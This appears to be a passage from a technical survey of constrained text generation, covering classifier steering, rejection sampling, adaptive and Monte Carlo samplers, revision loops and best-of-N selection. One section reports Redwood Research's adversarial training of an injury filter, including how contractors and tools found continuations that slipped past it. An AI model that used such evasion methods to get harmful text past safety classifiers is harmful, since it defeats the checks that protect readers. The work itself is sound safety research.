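Ahmed and colleagues sampled repeatedly and report the worst of ten outputs as well as the mean. In a test on 600 openings of film reviews, the mean score for positive sentiment, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 57.1 without steering and 93.1 with SConE. The worst score among the ten reviews for each opening averaged 12.8 without steering and 84.5 with SConE. The worst scores are much more informative about the tail than the means, but they are still averaged over openings, so a few openings could have had very negative reviews.

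Their "sentiment probability" figures, 100 per cent for SConE and 95.5 per cent for the unsteered model, need care because they define the term in two ways. One definition is the share of openings for which at least nine reviews in ten score above 80. That cannot be right for the unsteered model, because its mean score would then have to be at least 68. The other definition, the share of openings with at least one sufficiently positive review in ten, fits the numbers. Under that definition, a model could reach 100 per cent even if nine in every ten of its reviews were negative.

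### Classifiers as judges

Except in the learner study, the couplets and the regular expressions, most of these satisfaction rates come from a classifier, whose errors limit what the rates can establish. The emotion classifier that Shin and colleagues used is 89.7 per cent accurate on its test set, so even a method that always produced the requested emotion would score only about 90 per cent. If the classifier erred just as often on generated replies, and its errors were spread evenly over the other five emotions, the measured 77 per cent would correspond to a true rate of about 86 per cent. But the classifier may make different errors on steered text than on the human dialogue in its test set, so the true rate could also be lower than the measured one.

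Classifiers can give very different results on the same texts. Lorandi and Belz applied three sentiment classifiers to the output of GeDi, which uses a smaller language model trained on positive and negative text to reweight tokens. The measured success rates were 95.0, 97.6 and 81.0 per cent. The classifier that gave the lowest rate missed 27 per cent of the positive reviews in a separate test, so some of the apparent failures may be classification errors.

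Results can fail to carry over for reasons other than the choice of judge. DExperts, which steers with one model trained on desirable text and another trained on undesirable text, originally scored 95.4 per cent on a set of neutral prompts. In the retest it scored 50.5 per cent, about what random guessing would give for two sentiments. The three classifiers all gave about 50 per cent across all four datasets, so a difference in how the two studies ran the system is a more likely explanation than a biased judge. For the eight results that Lorandi and Belz could compare with the original publications, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31.

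In the toxicity test of Ahmed and colleagues, the same classifier steers the model and evaluates its output. If the constraint is that this classifier must label the text non-toxic, the classifier is an exact checker and the reported rate is correct. But if the constraint is that people must not find the text toxic, the test misses every toxic text that the classifier labels non-toxic. Steering with the classifier does not make such texts rarer relative to harmless ones.

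A classifier also has to assign a label to nonsense. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) examines classifier inversion, a related technique that works backwards from the classifier's desired output, and reports that the standard attribute classifier assigns default labels to badly degraded text. A text could therefore count as a success without expressing the attribute. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model used as an additional judge, found an average of 0.80 of the three requested attributes in each output, fewer than the 1.2 expected by chance. Of 20 outputs, nine were jumbles of words or characters, and the other 11 were grammatical but on unrelated subjects.

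### An experiment that would separate the errors

To separate the effect of classifier error from that of pruning, we need a task where we can eliminate either one. A Markov model with a regular constraint would be suitable, because the step-by-step calculation gives h exactly and an automaton can check every output. The experiment would run the sampler with exact and learned scores, using both the full vocabulary and a pruned one for each. It would omit FUDGE's later cut to ten tokens, because that adds another source of error.

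All four combinations are necessary because the two errors can reinforce each other. In the earlier example with *red*, *blue* and *green*, pruning would appear harmless in a test with exact scores, but it raises the violation rate from 4.8 to 16.7 per cent when the score for *red* is faulty.

A further experimental condition could separate the two kinds of classifier error. The sampler would use the learned scores but set them to zero for every doomed prefix, which the exact values of h identify. Any violations that disappear must have come from positive scores on doomed prefixes. If the sampler uses the whole vocabulary, any remaining distortion must come from wrong scores on viable prefixes.

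For each condition, the experimenter would draw many texts from each of many prompts and record each prompt's violation rate and how often the sampler got stuck. The experimenter could also measure distortion by drawing texts from g and averaging log(g(x)/q(x)), since the probabilities under both g and the sampler's distribution q are known in such a small model. If the sampler can never produce some valid texts, this average is infinite, and the statistical distance is a better measure.

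Results from a Markov model might not carry over to a large language model, where exact values of h are out of reach. But part of the diagnosis is possible there as well. Take the failed couplets in which a single token could still have completed the line correctly, or in which the sampler was one token from the end. At that point, the experimenter could append each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens in turn and run the checker on the result:

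- If one of the 200 candidates would have passed, the sampler had a valid choice, and the scores or the later cut to ten tokens led it elsewhere.
- If only excluded tokens would have passed, pruning removed every valid way to finish the line with one token.
- If no token would have passed, the line either needed a longer ending or had already gone wrong at an earlier step.

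## Rejection sampling with an exact checker

The program that diagnoses a failed couplet could also keep it from reaching the user. If a system samples whole texts and returns a text only if an exact checker accepts it, no output violates the constraint, however bad the sampler is. The sampler's quality still determines how many texts the system discards and which valid ones it returns.

### Drawing from the base model

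Suppose the drafts come from the base model. The system returns a particular valid text x on the first draw with probability p(x). It returns x on the second draw if the first draft fails, which has probability 1 − Z, and the second draft is x. Adding up all the rounds gives

p(x) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(x) / Z = g(x)

So the returned texts follow the exact conditional distribution, even though the procedure never computes h or Z. Each draw succeeds independently with probability Z, so the average number of draws is 1/Z.

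Kim and colleagues measured Z for Gemma-2B, a small open model, under the constraint that a 30-token text contain the string "amazing". About 0.23 per cent of the model's texts do, so rejection sampling takes 435 draws on average. Half the time about 300 draws are enough, but one time in 20 it takes more than 1,300.

If every token can violate the constraint, the average number of draws needed grows exponentially with output length. In the "no c" task, it is about 58 for 10 tokens, 3,300 for 20 tokens and 4 × 10¹⁷ for 100 tokens.

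For some tasks, no algorithm that can check only finished texts does much better than rejection sampling. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* with a base model that writes D − 1 random bits and then a final bit that makes the number of ones odd. If the first D − 1 bits match one secret string, the final bit makes the number even instead. The constraint is an even number of ones, so the model can write only one valid text, and finding it takes on the order of 2ᴰ⁻¹ calls to the model.

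### When the attempts run out

With an acceptance rate of 0.0023 and a limit of 1,000 drafts, the chance that every draft fails is (1 − 0.0023)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. A limit of 2,000 lowers it to 1 per cent and a limit of 3,000 to 0.1 per cent, but no finite limit lowers it to zero.

The system then has to return nothing or give up the guarantee. If it returns its last draft, the violation rate is 10 per cent. Picking the draft that a classifier scores highest doesn't help, because the exact checker has already rejected every draft.

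Returning nothing preserves the guarantee for the texts that the system does return. It also causes no distortion for a single prompt, since an accepted draft has the same distribution in every round. However, it affects which prompts get an answer. Suppose one prompt has an acceptance rate of 0.05 and another 0.0005. With 1,000 draws, the system almost always answers the first prompt but returns nothing for the second 61 per cent of the time. The average abstention rate, about 30 per cent, is far from the rate for either prompt. If Z is zero, as for the couplet whose first line ends in a word missing from the dictionary, the system never answers.

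### GUARD: training a better proposal

Statisticians call the distribution that supplies the drafts the proposal. GUARD, the method of Kim and colleagues, trains a proposal a′ that satisfies the constraint more often than the base model, and then draws from a′ until the checker accepts. Let AR be the acceptance rate of a′, and let g′ be the distribution of the returned texts, so that g′(x) = a′(x) b(x) / AR. Theorem 2 of Kim and colleagues is the identity that separated violations from distortion in the analysis of classifier error, with AR in place of 1 − v:

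KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log AR

The divergence of the proposal from the exact conditional distribution equals the distortion of the returned texts plus −log AR, which is zero if every draft passes and grows as the acceptance rate AR falls. On valid texts, a′(x) equals AR × g′(x), so log(g(x)/a′(x)) equals log(g(x)/g′(x)) − log AR. Averaging over texts from g gives the theorem.

Neither term can be negative, so training that lowers KL(g‖a′) lowers a ceiling on both. A high acceptance rate alone limits only the cost.

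Two samplers for the "amazing" task show the extremes. Rejection sampling from the base model has no distortion, and the negative log of its acceptance rate is −log 0.0023, or 6.07. Kim and colleagues also tried a sampler that lets the model write 29 tokens and, if "amazing" has not appeared, forces it as the thirtieth. Every draft passes, so the negative log acceptance rate is zero, but the distortion was 6.06. The two values nearly match because texts in which "amazing" appears before the last token keep their base probabilities, which are 435 times too low. Nearly all the output consists of ordinary texts with "amazing" added at the end.

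Kim and colleagues compared three ways to obtain a proposal:

- Prompting tells the model to include the word and needs no training.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on base-model drafts that passed the checker. At an acceptance rate of 0.0023, 800,000 drafts yield only about 1,840 training texts.
- Distributional policy gradient (DPG) draws drafts from the current proposal and raises the probability of each valid draft x with a weight of g(x)/a′(x), which is largest for valid texts that the proposal writes too rarely. As the proposal improves, more drafts pass and training gets more examples.

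The best results came from a combination. It first trained the model on valid drafts from 10,000 prompted attempts and then continued with DPG.

With 800,000 training drafts, this raised the acceptance rate for "amazing" from 0.0023 to 0.416, so a valid text takes 2.4draws on average instead of 435. The chance that twenty draws all fail is about 0.002 per cent. The remaining distortion, KL(g‖g′), was 0.633. After about 1,850 returned texts, the training has saved as many drafts as it used, not counting the computation for the training updates.

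The second experiment used GPT-2, fine-tuned on short everyday stories. Given two gloomy opening sentences, the model had to continue the story so that a sentiment classifier scored the last sentence above 0.98. GUARD raised the share of drafts accepted from 0.5% to 30.6%. The guarantee here covers the classifier's score, and a reader may judge the sentence differently.

Prompting also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the accepted texts more alike. The table gives the overlap in five-word sequences between texts and the average similarity of their meanings. Higher values of either mean less diversity.

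| Source of accepted texts | Overlap, "amazing" | Similarity, "amazing" | Overlap, stories | Similarity, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.032 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| DPG proposal | 0.040 | 0.372 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Prompted model | 0.156 | 0.488 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

The prompted model tended to use "amazing" near the beginning of the text, while the word appears almost anywhere in the base model's valid texts. The prompted model's stories turned cheerful abruptly, soon after the gloomy opening. All of these texts passed the checker, so a satisfaction rate would not have revealed the difference.

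More rejection can remove some of the distortion that training leaves. Quasi-rejection sampling accepts a valid draft x with probability g(x)/(βa′(x)), capped at 1, so it discards some of the drafts that the proposal produces too often. A larger β brings the output closer to g but rejects more drafts. Starting from a deliberately poor proposal, Kim and colleagues halved the divergence with 1.36 times as much computation, and cut it to a tenth with almost 10 times as much. Independent Metropolis–Hastings, a standard random-walk method, needed 10 and 50 times as much for the same reductions. The study measured the divergence only through the position of "amazing" in the text, which gives a lower limit on the true divergence.

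Any sampler can serve as the proposal, including FUDGE, which succeeds on 44 per cent of couplets. If that rate held for every first line, it would take 2.3 draws on average to get a correct line. But rejection cannot restore valid texts that FUDGE's pruning excludes, and if the pruning excludes any, KL(g‖a′) is infinite. GUARD's experiments avoided such pruning by sampling from the full vocabulary.

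### Rejecting single tokens

If a checker can detect that no valid text starts with a given prefix, the sampler can reject a token at once instead of finishing the text first. Botta and colleagues calculate the difference this makes for a base model that writes D random bits when only the string of D zeros is valid. On average, rejecting whole texts takes D × 2ᴰ calls to the model, while rejecting single tokens takes 2D. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million calls versus 40.

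With a perfect prefix check, token-level rejection always satisfies the constraint, but it generally samples from the wrong distribution. Botta and colleagues prove this for random bits with the constraint that at least one bit be 0. With three bits, seven strings are valid, and each should have probability 1/7. The check rejects nothing until the model has written 11, and then it allows only 0. So 110 gets the probability of 111 as well as its own, 1/4 in total, while the other six valid strings get 1/8 each.

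The adaptive method of Lipkin and colleagues makes token-level rejection cheaper by removing each rejected token before drawing again. By itself this leaves the distortion unchanged. The full method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, also estimates the information needed to correct it, which is the share of the base model's next-token probability that passes the check. After finding a valid token, the method keeps drawing until it finds a valid token a second time. The estimate is

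(1 − base probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) / (1 + total number of rejected tokens)

Suppose an invalid token has probability 0.6 and the only valid one has 0.4. If the first draw is valid, the estimate is 1 when the second draw is also valid and 1/2 otherwise, so it averages 0.7. If the first draw is invalid, the estimate is 0.4/2 = 0.2. The overall average is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is the valid token's probability. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the average is always correct.

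### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo uses these shares to correct the distortion. It generates several texts in parallel and gives each a weight, which it multiplies at every step by the share of probability that passed the check. It occasionally copies texts with high weights and drops texts with low ones, so a text tends to disappear after reaching a point where almost none of the probability passes the check.

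The weights work because token-level rejection divides each token's probability by exactly this share, so multiplying by it cancels the division. In Alpay and Senturk's example, where only "a" and "ba" are valid, token-level rejection returns "a" with probability 0.6 and "ba" with probability 0.4. The weight is 0.1 for "a" and 0.01 for "ba". Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.06 and 0.004, which have the same ratio as the exact probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06.

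That holds on average over many texts, but a user wants one. The algorithm can pick one of its finished texts with probability proportional to weight. If it has only one text to pick from, the weights have no effect, and "a" still comes out with probability 0.60. With two texts the probability is 0.80, and with ten it is 0.93. In a task with many more valid texts, ten would be far too few. Sequential Monte Carlo approaches the right distribution only as the number of parallel texts grows, and Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) object in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that it has no principled rule for when to stop adding them. However many texts it runs, any text it returns satisfies the constraint, because a text that breaks the constraint gets weight zero. If all the weights are zero, the system has nothing to return.

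### Learning from rejected drafts

Plain rejection sampling can draw the same invalid prefix hundreds of times. Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), the method of Parys and colleagues, records prefixes that cannot lead to a valid output and never draws them again. It still samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on the constraint.

CARS stores in a tree the prefixes it has found that cannot lead to a valid text. For every prefix s, it tracks u(s), the probability that the base model, continuing from s, avoids everything in the tree. It picks each token v with probability p(v | s) × u(sv) / u(s), which is the exact next-token rule with u in place of h. At first the tree is empty, so u is 1 everywhere and CARS draws from the base model. As the tree grows, u falls towards h but never below it. The drafts follow the base model's distribution conditioned on avoiding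 the stored prefixes. This excludes no valid texts, so their relative probabilities stay the same. A final check rejects the drafts that still violate the constraint.

CARS needs fewer drafts than an older adaptive method because it rules out more invalid text after each one. Parys and colleagues use the example of sums such as 1+0+1, built from the digits 0 and 1. If the model writes "0++", the older method records only that prefix, which removes about 9 per cent of the base model's probability. CARS also records every token that would have been wrong at the start, after "0" and after "0+", and removes more than 60 per cent. The acceptance rate is Z divided by the probability that remains, so the older method raises it by a tenth, while CARS multiplies it by more than 2.5.

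In tests that generated input files for the SQLite database engine, the older method in some cases still rejected over 99 per cent of drafts after 1,000 samples. CARS reduced the rejection rate to between 70 and 95 per cent after 100 samples.

Parys and colleagues prove that the acceptance rate never falls as the tree grows, and that each draft is expected to remove no more probability than the one before. CARS can skip a prefix check that is too slow, and this affects only its speed. But the tree applies to a single prompt, and the first draft is as likely to fail as in plain rejection sampling, so the method suits tasks that need many texts from the same prompt.

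### Backtracking

A sampler can also delete a few tokens and continue from there, rather than discarding a whole draft or a single token. Botta and colleagues tested a simple version with a trained prefix classifier. When the classifier rejects a prefix, the algorithm erases a fixed number of tokens, rewrites those positions with the model's most probable tokens and resumes sampling. In generating test cases for Python functions, this improved accuracy and diversity over the usual alternatives and used less computation. It doesn't guarantee that outputs satisfy the constraint, because the algorithm stops consulting the classifier after a limited number of deletions. It also doesn't guarantee the right distribution, because it always rewrites with the most probable tokens.

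VGB, the method of Rohatgi and colleagues, chooses its deletions at random with probabilities that preserve the right distribution. At each step, it does nothing with probability 1/2. Otherwise it makes one of these moves from the current prefix s:

- append a token v, with weight p(v | s) × f(sv)
- delete the last token, with weight f(s)

The weights for appending are the same as in reweighted decoding, so the main change is the option to delete. If all the scores are correct, the averaging identity makes the appending weights add up to the deletion weight, so appending and deleting are equally likely. If the classifier's score for s is too high relative to the scores of its continuations, deletion becomes more likely, and if every continuation scores zero, deletion is the only possible move.

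This gives the right distribution even when the scores of unfinished prefixes are wrong. Let N(s) be the sum of all the weights at s, and suppose that the walk spends time at each prefix in proportion to p(s) × N(s). Moves from s to sv then happen at a rate proportional to p(s) × p(v | s) × f(sv), and moves back at a rate proportional to p(sv) × f(sv). These rates are equal because p(sv) = p(s) × p(v | s), so the proportions don't change. At a finished text x the only move is deletion, so N(x) = f(x). If an exact checker supplies b(x) as the final score, the scores of unfinished prefixes cancel out and the walk spends time at finished texts in proportion to p(x) b(x), which is the exact conditional distribution up to a constant.

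They still affect how long the walk takes. The main theorem assumes an exact final check and scores within a factor of 1 + ε of h at every unfinished prefix. For texts of length H, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it says that after

H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

steps, the walk is at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and that such texts are within a statistical distance δ of the exact conditional distribution. If the walk ends at an unfinished prefix, the system runs it again. With these reruns the total grows as H³, which Rohatgi and colleagues say a known refinement reduces to H².

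In the "no c" example with scores off by 10 per cent, reweighted decoding was at a distance of 0.98 from the target at 10,000 tokens. VGB can get as close to the target as the user likes, but H² is 100 million steps at that length, compared with 10,000 for reweighted decoding. At 100 tokens, H² is only 10,000 steps, while plain rejection sampling needs 4 × 10¹⁷ drafts.

The theorem also requires every doomed prefix to score exactly zero, and neural classifiers don't produce exact zeros. Without them, the walk still cannot reach a finished text that violates the constraint, because such a text has weight zero. But the theorem's time limit no longer holds, and the walk could spend a very long time among doomed prefixes.

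In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first finished text, which saves time but can bias the output, as they acknowledge. They compared VGB with reweighted decoding on several tasks:

- For Python test cases, both methods returned only valid outputs. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 70, against 92 for reweighted decoding, a gap of about two standard errors. The types of object and the share of distinct outputs hardly differed.
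- For English text without the letter "e", they used a simple formula instead of a trained classifier. A language model acting as judge found VGB's texts more coherent, and a larger model gave them higher probabilities.

On a third task, balanced brackets, they also varied the settings of two common methods that choose among several candidate blocks of text. No setting beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity, and the improvements mostly required more computation.

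### Asking the model to revise

All these methods draw again when an output fails. A system can also tell the model what was wrong and ask for a correction. Two studies from September 2026 tested this with exact checks.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) allowed 19 models up to eight revisions. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, with details such as how many words to add or remove. The three groups of 480 tasks covered exact word counts with required phrases, required words in set places, and sentence counts combined with banned words or limits on sentence length. The average success rate ranged from 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

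To compare revision with resampling, take each model's success rate on its first draft and calculate how often at least one of nine independent drafts would pass. The result is an upper limit, because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the model. For exact word counts:

| Model | First draft | After up to eight revisions | Nine independent drafts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 38% |
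| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 27% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 15.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.9% | 9.6% | 16% |

For the first three models, revision is far better than resampling could be. For the two Qwen models it may be worse.

A likely reason is that revisions depend on earlier drafts, whereas each draw in rejection sampling has the same chance of success regardless of earlier draws. In the study, 85 per cent of the failed attempts at exact word counts repeated an earlier draft word for word, and 55 per cent ended with three identical drafts. When Jiang and colleagues continued 144 selected failures to round 32, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them from Llama 3.1 8B.

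They also deleted the earlier conversation from attempts that had begun to repeat themselves, keeping only the task, the current draft and the feedback. The share of these attempts that produced a new draft next rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but the final success rate rose by only 11 and 5 points, respectively.

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, gave the model less freedom. A passage's reading level, averaged over four standard formulas, had to fall within a set range. The model could only replace words or restructure sentences, and a program kept an edit only if it brought the passage closer to the range and preserved enough of the names, numbers and keywords. Within five rounds, between 92.5 and 98.8 per cent of passages reached the range, depending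 on the model. With a single prompt, 21.1 to 31.6 per cent did, but the model had to write a new passage instead of editing an existing one, so feedback does not explain the whole gap.

The requests varied in difficulty. If all had been equally hard, a success rate of 31.6 per cent per draft would have given six independent drafts a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At the two most advanced levels, drafts from a single prompt overshot the middle of the range by about 9 to 12 school grades on average, so new drafts from the same prompt would probably keep missing. Feedback on the direction of the error is most useful in such cases.

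Between 1.2 and 7.5 per cent of the passages were still outside the range, so a revision loop, like rejection sampling with a limit, must return only text that passes the check and otherwise return nothing. Rejection sampling also comes with a proof that accepted drafts follow g, and revision loops have no equivalent. The check by Zhou and colleagues would accept a passage in which "increased by 20 per cent" had become "decreased by 20 per cent", because the number is still there. Neither study measured how much the revised texts differ from the valid texts that the same model would have written unaided.

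## Experiments with learned checkers

Unlike word count or rhyme, harmlessness and formality cannot be computed exactly by a program, so a system that draws and discards drafts needs a trained model to check for them. Rejection sampling then guarantees only that every returned text has passed the checker, not that it has the required property. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can satisfy its filter and still return undesirable text if the filter misjudges the real requirement.

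In GUARD's story task, the sentiment classifier accepted only 0.5 per cent of the base model's drafts. If it wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the endings that readers would not call positive, those errors could make up as much as a fifth of the accepted stories. GUARD's trained proposal would not remove them, because it imitates the base model's distribution over all the texts that the classifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

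### The violation rate among accepted texts

The size of the problem depends on three rates:

- r, the share of drafts that violate the constraint
- m, the miss rate, which is the share of violating drafts that the checker accepts
- f, the false alarm rate, which is the share of valid drafts that the checker rejects

A draft is bad and accepted with probability rm, and good and accepted with probability (1 − r)(1 − f). The violation rate among accepted texts is therefore

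rm / (rm + (1 − r)(1 − f))

With r = 5 per cent, m = 1 per cent and f = 25 per cent, this is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.7125), or about 0.07 per cent. The checker makes violations about 70 times rarer, and the system needs 1.4 drafts on average.

Further resampling does not lower the rate, because the system stops at the first accepted draft, and that draft has the same 0.07 per cent chance of violating the constraint whether it comes in the first round or the thousandth. Only an exact checker, with m = 0, reduces the rate to zero.

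False alarms cause no violations, but they require extra drafts and distort the output. A filter against violence that rejected every mention of a knife would also remove most recipes, no matter how many drafts the system generated.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to make a learned checker as reliable as possible (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model received three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth that introduced no new injury. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise.

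Contractors labelled about 166,000 examples, and the team trained a classifier on them to estimate the probability that a continuation contained an injury. A filter rejected every continuation with an estimated probability above roughly 0.2 per cent. For each prompt, the system sampled up to 100 continuations, and it returned nothing if the filter rejected them all.

Although the threshold was this strict, it barely affected the quality of the stories. In a comparison on 5,000 prompts, people preferred the filtered text to the unfiltered text 49.3 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality.

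The test set contained 100,033 ordinary continuations. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. By these labels, 2,447 continuations (2.4 per cent) were injurious. The baseline classifier missed two of them and rejected 25.5 per cent of the harmless ones. With these numbers, the formula gives a violation rate of about 2.8 in 100,000 after filtering.

Ziegler and colleagues estimated 3.0 in 100,000. Their figure differs slightly from the formula's because they weighted all prompts equally, since in use each prompt gets one returned text however many drafts it takes. The formula pools all the accepted continuations, so it gives little weight to prompts whose continuations the classifier usually rejects.

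The team then tried adversarial training, searching for inputs that the classifier got wrong and training it on them. Contractors wrote deceptive examples, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them, and a tool suggested word substitutions that would lower the classifier's estimate. After three rounds, the classifier again missed two of the 2,447 injuries. Its estimated violation rate was 2.2 in 100,000, down from 3.0, but with so few misses the difference could easily be due to chance.

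Contractors could still find failures of the final classifier, but they took about twice as long as they did for the baseline. With the tool, they needed 26 minutes on average instead of 13, and without it, 44 instead of 20. In one example that got past the baseline, the narrator claims to be fine, is told to look at his or her hand, and stubbornly asks what is wrong with it. The continuation, "It's your only one!", implies that the other hand is gone.

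The two results are compatible because a miss rate applies only to texts like those in the test set, and an attacker can search for texts that the checker misses. The count of two misses also depends on the labels, and the first two labellers disagreed on 391 of the test examples.

The team later judged that the project had fallen well short of its aim, a system in which nobody could find a failure, and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. Adversarial training had not made failures rarer in random samples or eliminated blatant failures. A team member took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 per cent, low enough to pass. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. It also noted that most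 of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, so the classifier had seen few blatant ones in training.

### Why hard prompts have the most accepted errors

The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds:

odds of a violation among accepted texts = odds among drafts × m / (1 − f)

With m = 1 per cent and f = 25 per cent, the checker divides the odds by 75, whatever the prompt. That is plenty when most drafts are good, but not when good drafts are rare:

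| Violating drafts | Violation rate among accepted texts | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 11% | 12 |
| 99% | 57% | 57 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 93 |

On a hard prompt, the model may write many bad drafts before a good one, and the checker could wrongly accept any of them. If a prompt has no valid answer, as with the couplet that had to rhyme with "prognosticate", an exact checker would never accept a draft, but this learned checker would accept a bad one after 100 attempts on average.

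Applying the formula to an average over prompts can therefore mislead. Suppose that two prompts are equally common, and that 1 per cent of drafts are bad for one and 90 per cent for the other. The violation rates after filtering are about 0.01 and 10.7 per cent, which average 5.4 per cent. Applied to the average share of bad drafts, 45.5 per cent, the formula gives only 1.1 per cent. It underestimates the average violation rate whenever prompts differ in their share of bad drafts and the checker accepts good drafts more often than bad ones.

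*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models this effect with two kinds of task. The parameters come from Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In the model, 58 per cent of tasks are easy, and a draft is correct 87 per cent of the time on these and 13 per cent of the time on the rest. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

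Of the programs the checker accepts, 16 per cent are wrong on the first attempt, 42 per cent on the second and 58 per cent on the third. The checker is the same throughout, but nearly all the easy tasks are finished by the later attempts, so most of the newly accepted programs are for hard tasks.

With unlimited attempts, every task ends with an accepted program, and 28 per cent of these programs are wrong. With only one attempt, the system would return a program for just 67 per cent of tasks, but would be wrong less often. Limiting attempts thus lowers the average violation rate, but only because the system abstains on more of the hard tasks.

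The best limit on attempts depends on how much harm an error does. At these parameters, the best limit is two if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, one if it does twice as much harm, and zero if it does ten times as much.

Stroebl and colleagues also tested real programs, using the benchmarks' original tests as the checker and much larger test sets to check which accepted programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

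Among the accepted programs, those by weaker models were wrong more often. Some models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. The formula predicts this pattern even if the miss rate is the same for every model, because weaker models write more bad drafts. Weaker models may also understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs, as Stroebl and colleagues speculate. When the penalty for an error was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this test. The share of errors rose steeply with the number of attempts for some models and gradually for others, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

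In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) simulated checkers with known error rates. Llama 3.1 8B cycled through the problems, skipping any for which the checker had already accepted an answer. The budget was three attempts per problem for GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and five for MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. The last two columns give the share of problems for which the checker accepted a correct answer.

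| Miss rate | False alarm rate | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 97.3% | 83.5% |
| 8% | 15% | 94.4% | 75.0% |
| 25% | 5% | 90.3% | 63.1% |

Losses are far larger on the harder set, as the odds formula implies, and larger than its average difficulty alone would produce. The model answered 46.5 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly at the first attempt. If all the questions had been equally hard, the checker in the last row would have accepted wrong answers to about 23 per cent of them, but 36.9 per cent ended without a correct answer.

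An imperfect checker can still look better than a perfect one when the budget is small. Meir and colleagues also tried the more obvious policy of staying with each problem until the checker accepts an answer. With a total budget equal to one attempt per GSM8K problem, this policy solved 33.6 per cent of the problems with a perfect checker and 67.5 per cent with the imperfect checker in the last row. When the imperfect checker missed a wrong answer, the model moved on from a problem that could otherwise have used up the whole budget.

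### Choosing the best of N drafts

Many systems have no fixed threshold for accepting a draft. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N drafts and returns the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to score the quality of outputs. It returns a draft even when all of them are bad. If 90 per cent of drafts violate the constraint, a set of ten contains no valid draft 35 per cent of the time, and the system then returns a violating draft even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

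A larger N makes it more likely that at least one of the drafts is valid. But it also raises the winning score, which has the same effect as a stricter threshold. This helps only if, as scores rise, bad drafts become rare faster than good ones.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct draft and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that the scores of each group follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of n scores is then roughly

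μ + σ × √(2 ln n)

The means matter most when n is small and the standard deviations when n is large. If correct drafts score higher on average but the scores of incorrect drafts vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. Writing c for correct and w for wrong, the two maxima meet at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For example, suppose the scores of correct drafts have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of incorrect drafts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Then n* is e², or about 7. With 1,000 drafts, the best incorrect score is around 5.6 and the best correct one is around 4.7, so the draft with the highest reward will usually be incorrect.

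The same scores would also cause problems for rejection sampling with a fixed threshold. The checker multiplies the odds of a violation by m / (1 − f), which is about 0.5 at a threshold of 1. This factor rises to 1 at a threshold of 3, where the checker does not reduce violations, and to about 14 at a threshold of 5, where it makes them much more common than among the drafts. Redwood's strict threshold worked because injurious continuations very rarely got the lowest estimates, which strictness alone would not have ensured.

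Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy did rise and then fall.

One remedy is to stop drawing early. After at least 32 drafts, a program fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct drafts, and stops if the number of drafts has already passed the estimated n*. This beat ordinary best-of-N with fewer drafts where accuracy would have fallen, but brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising. The rule needs no labels, but it relies on correct drafts scoring higher on average, and all the drafts it draws before stopping may be wrong.

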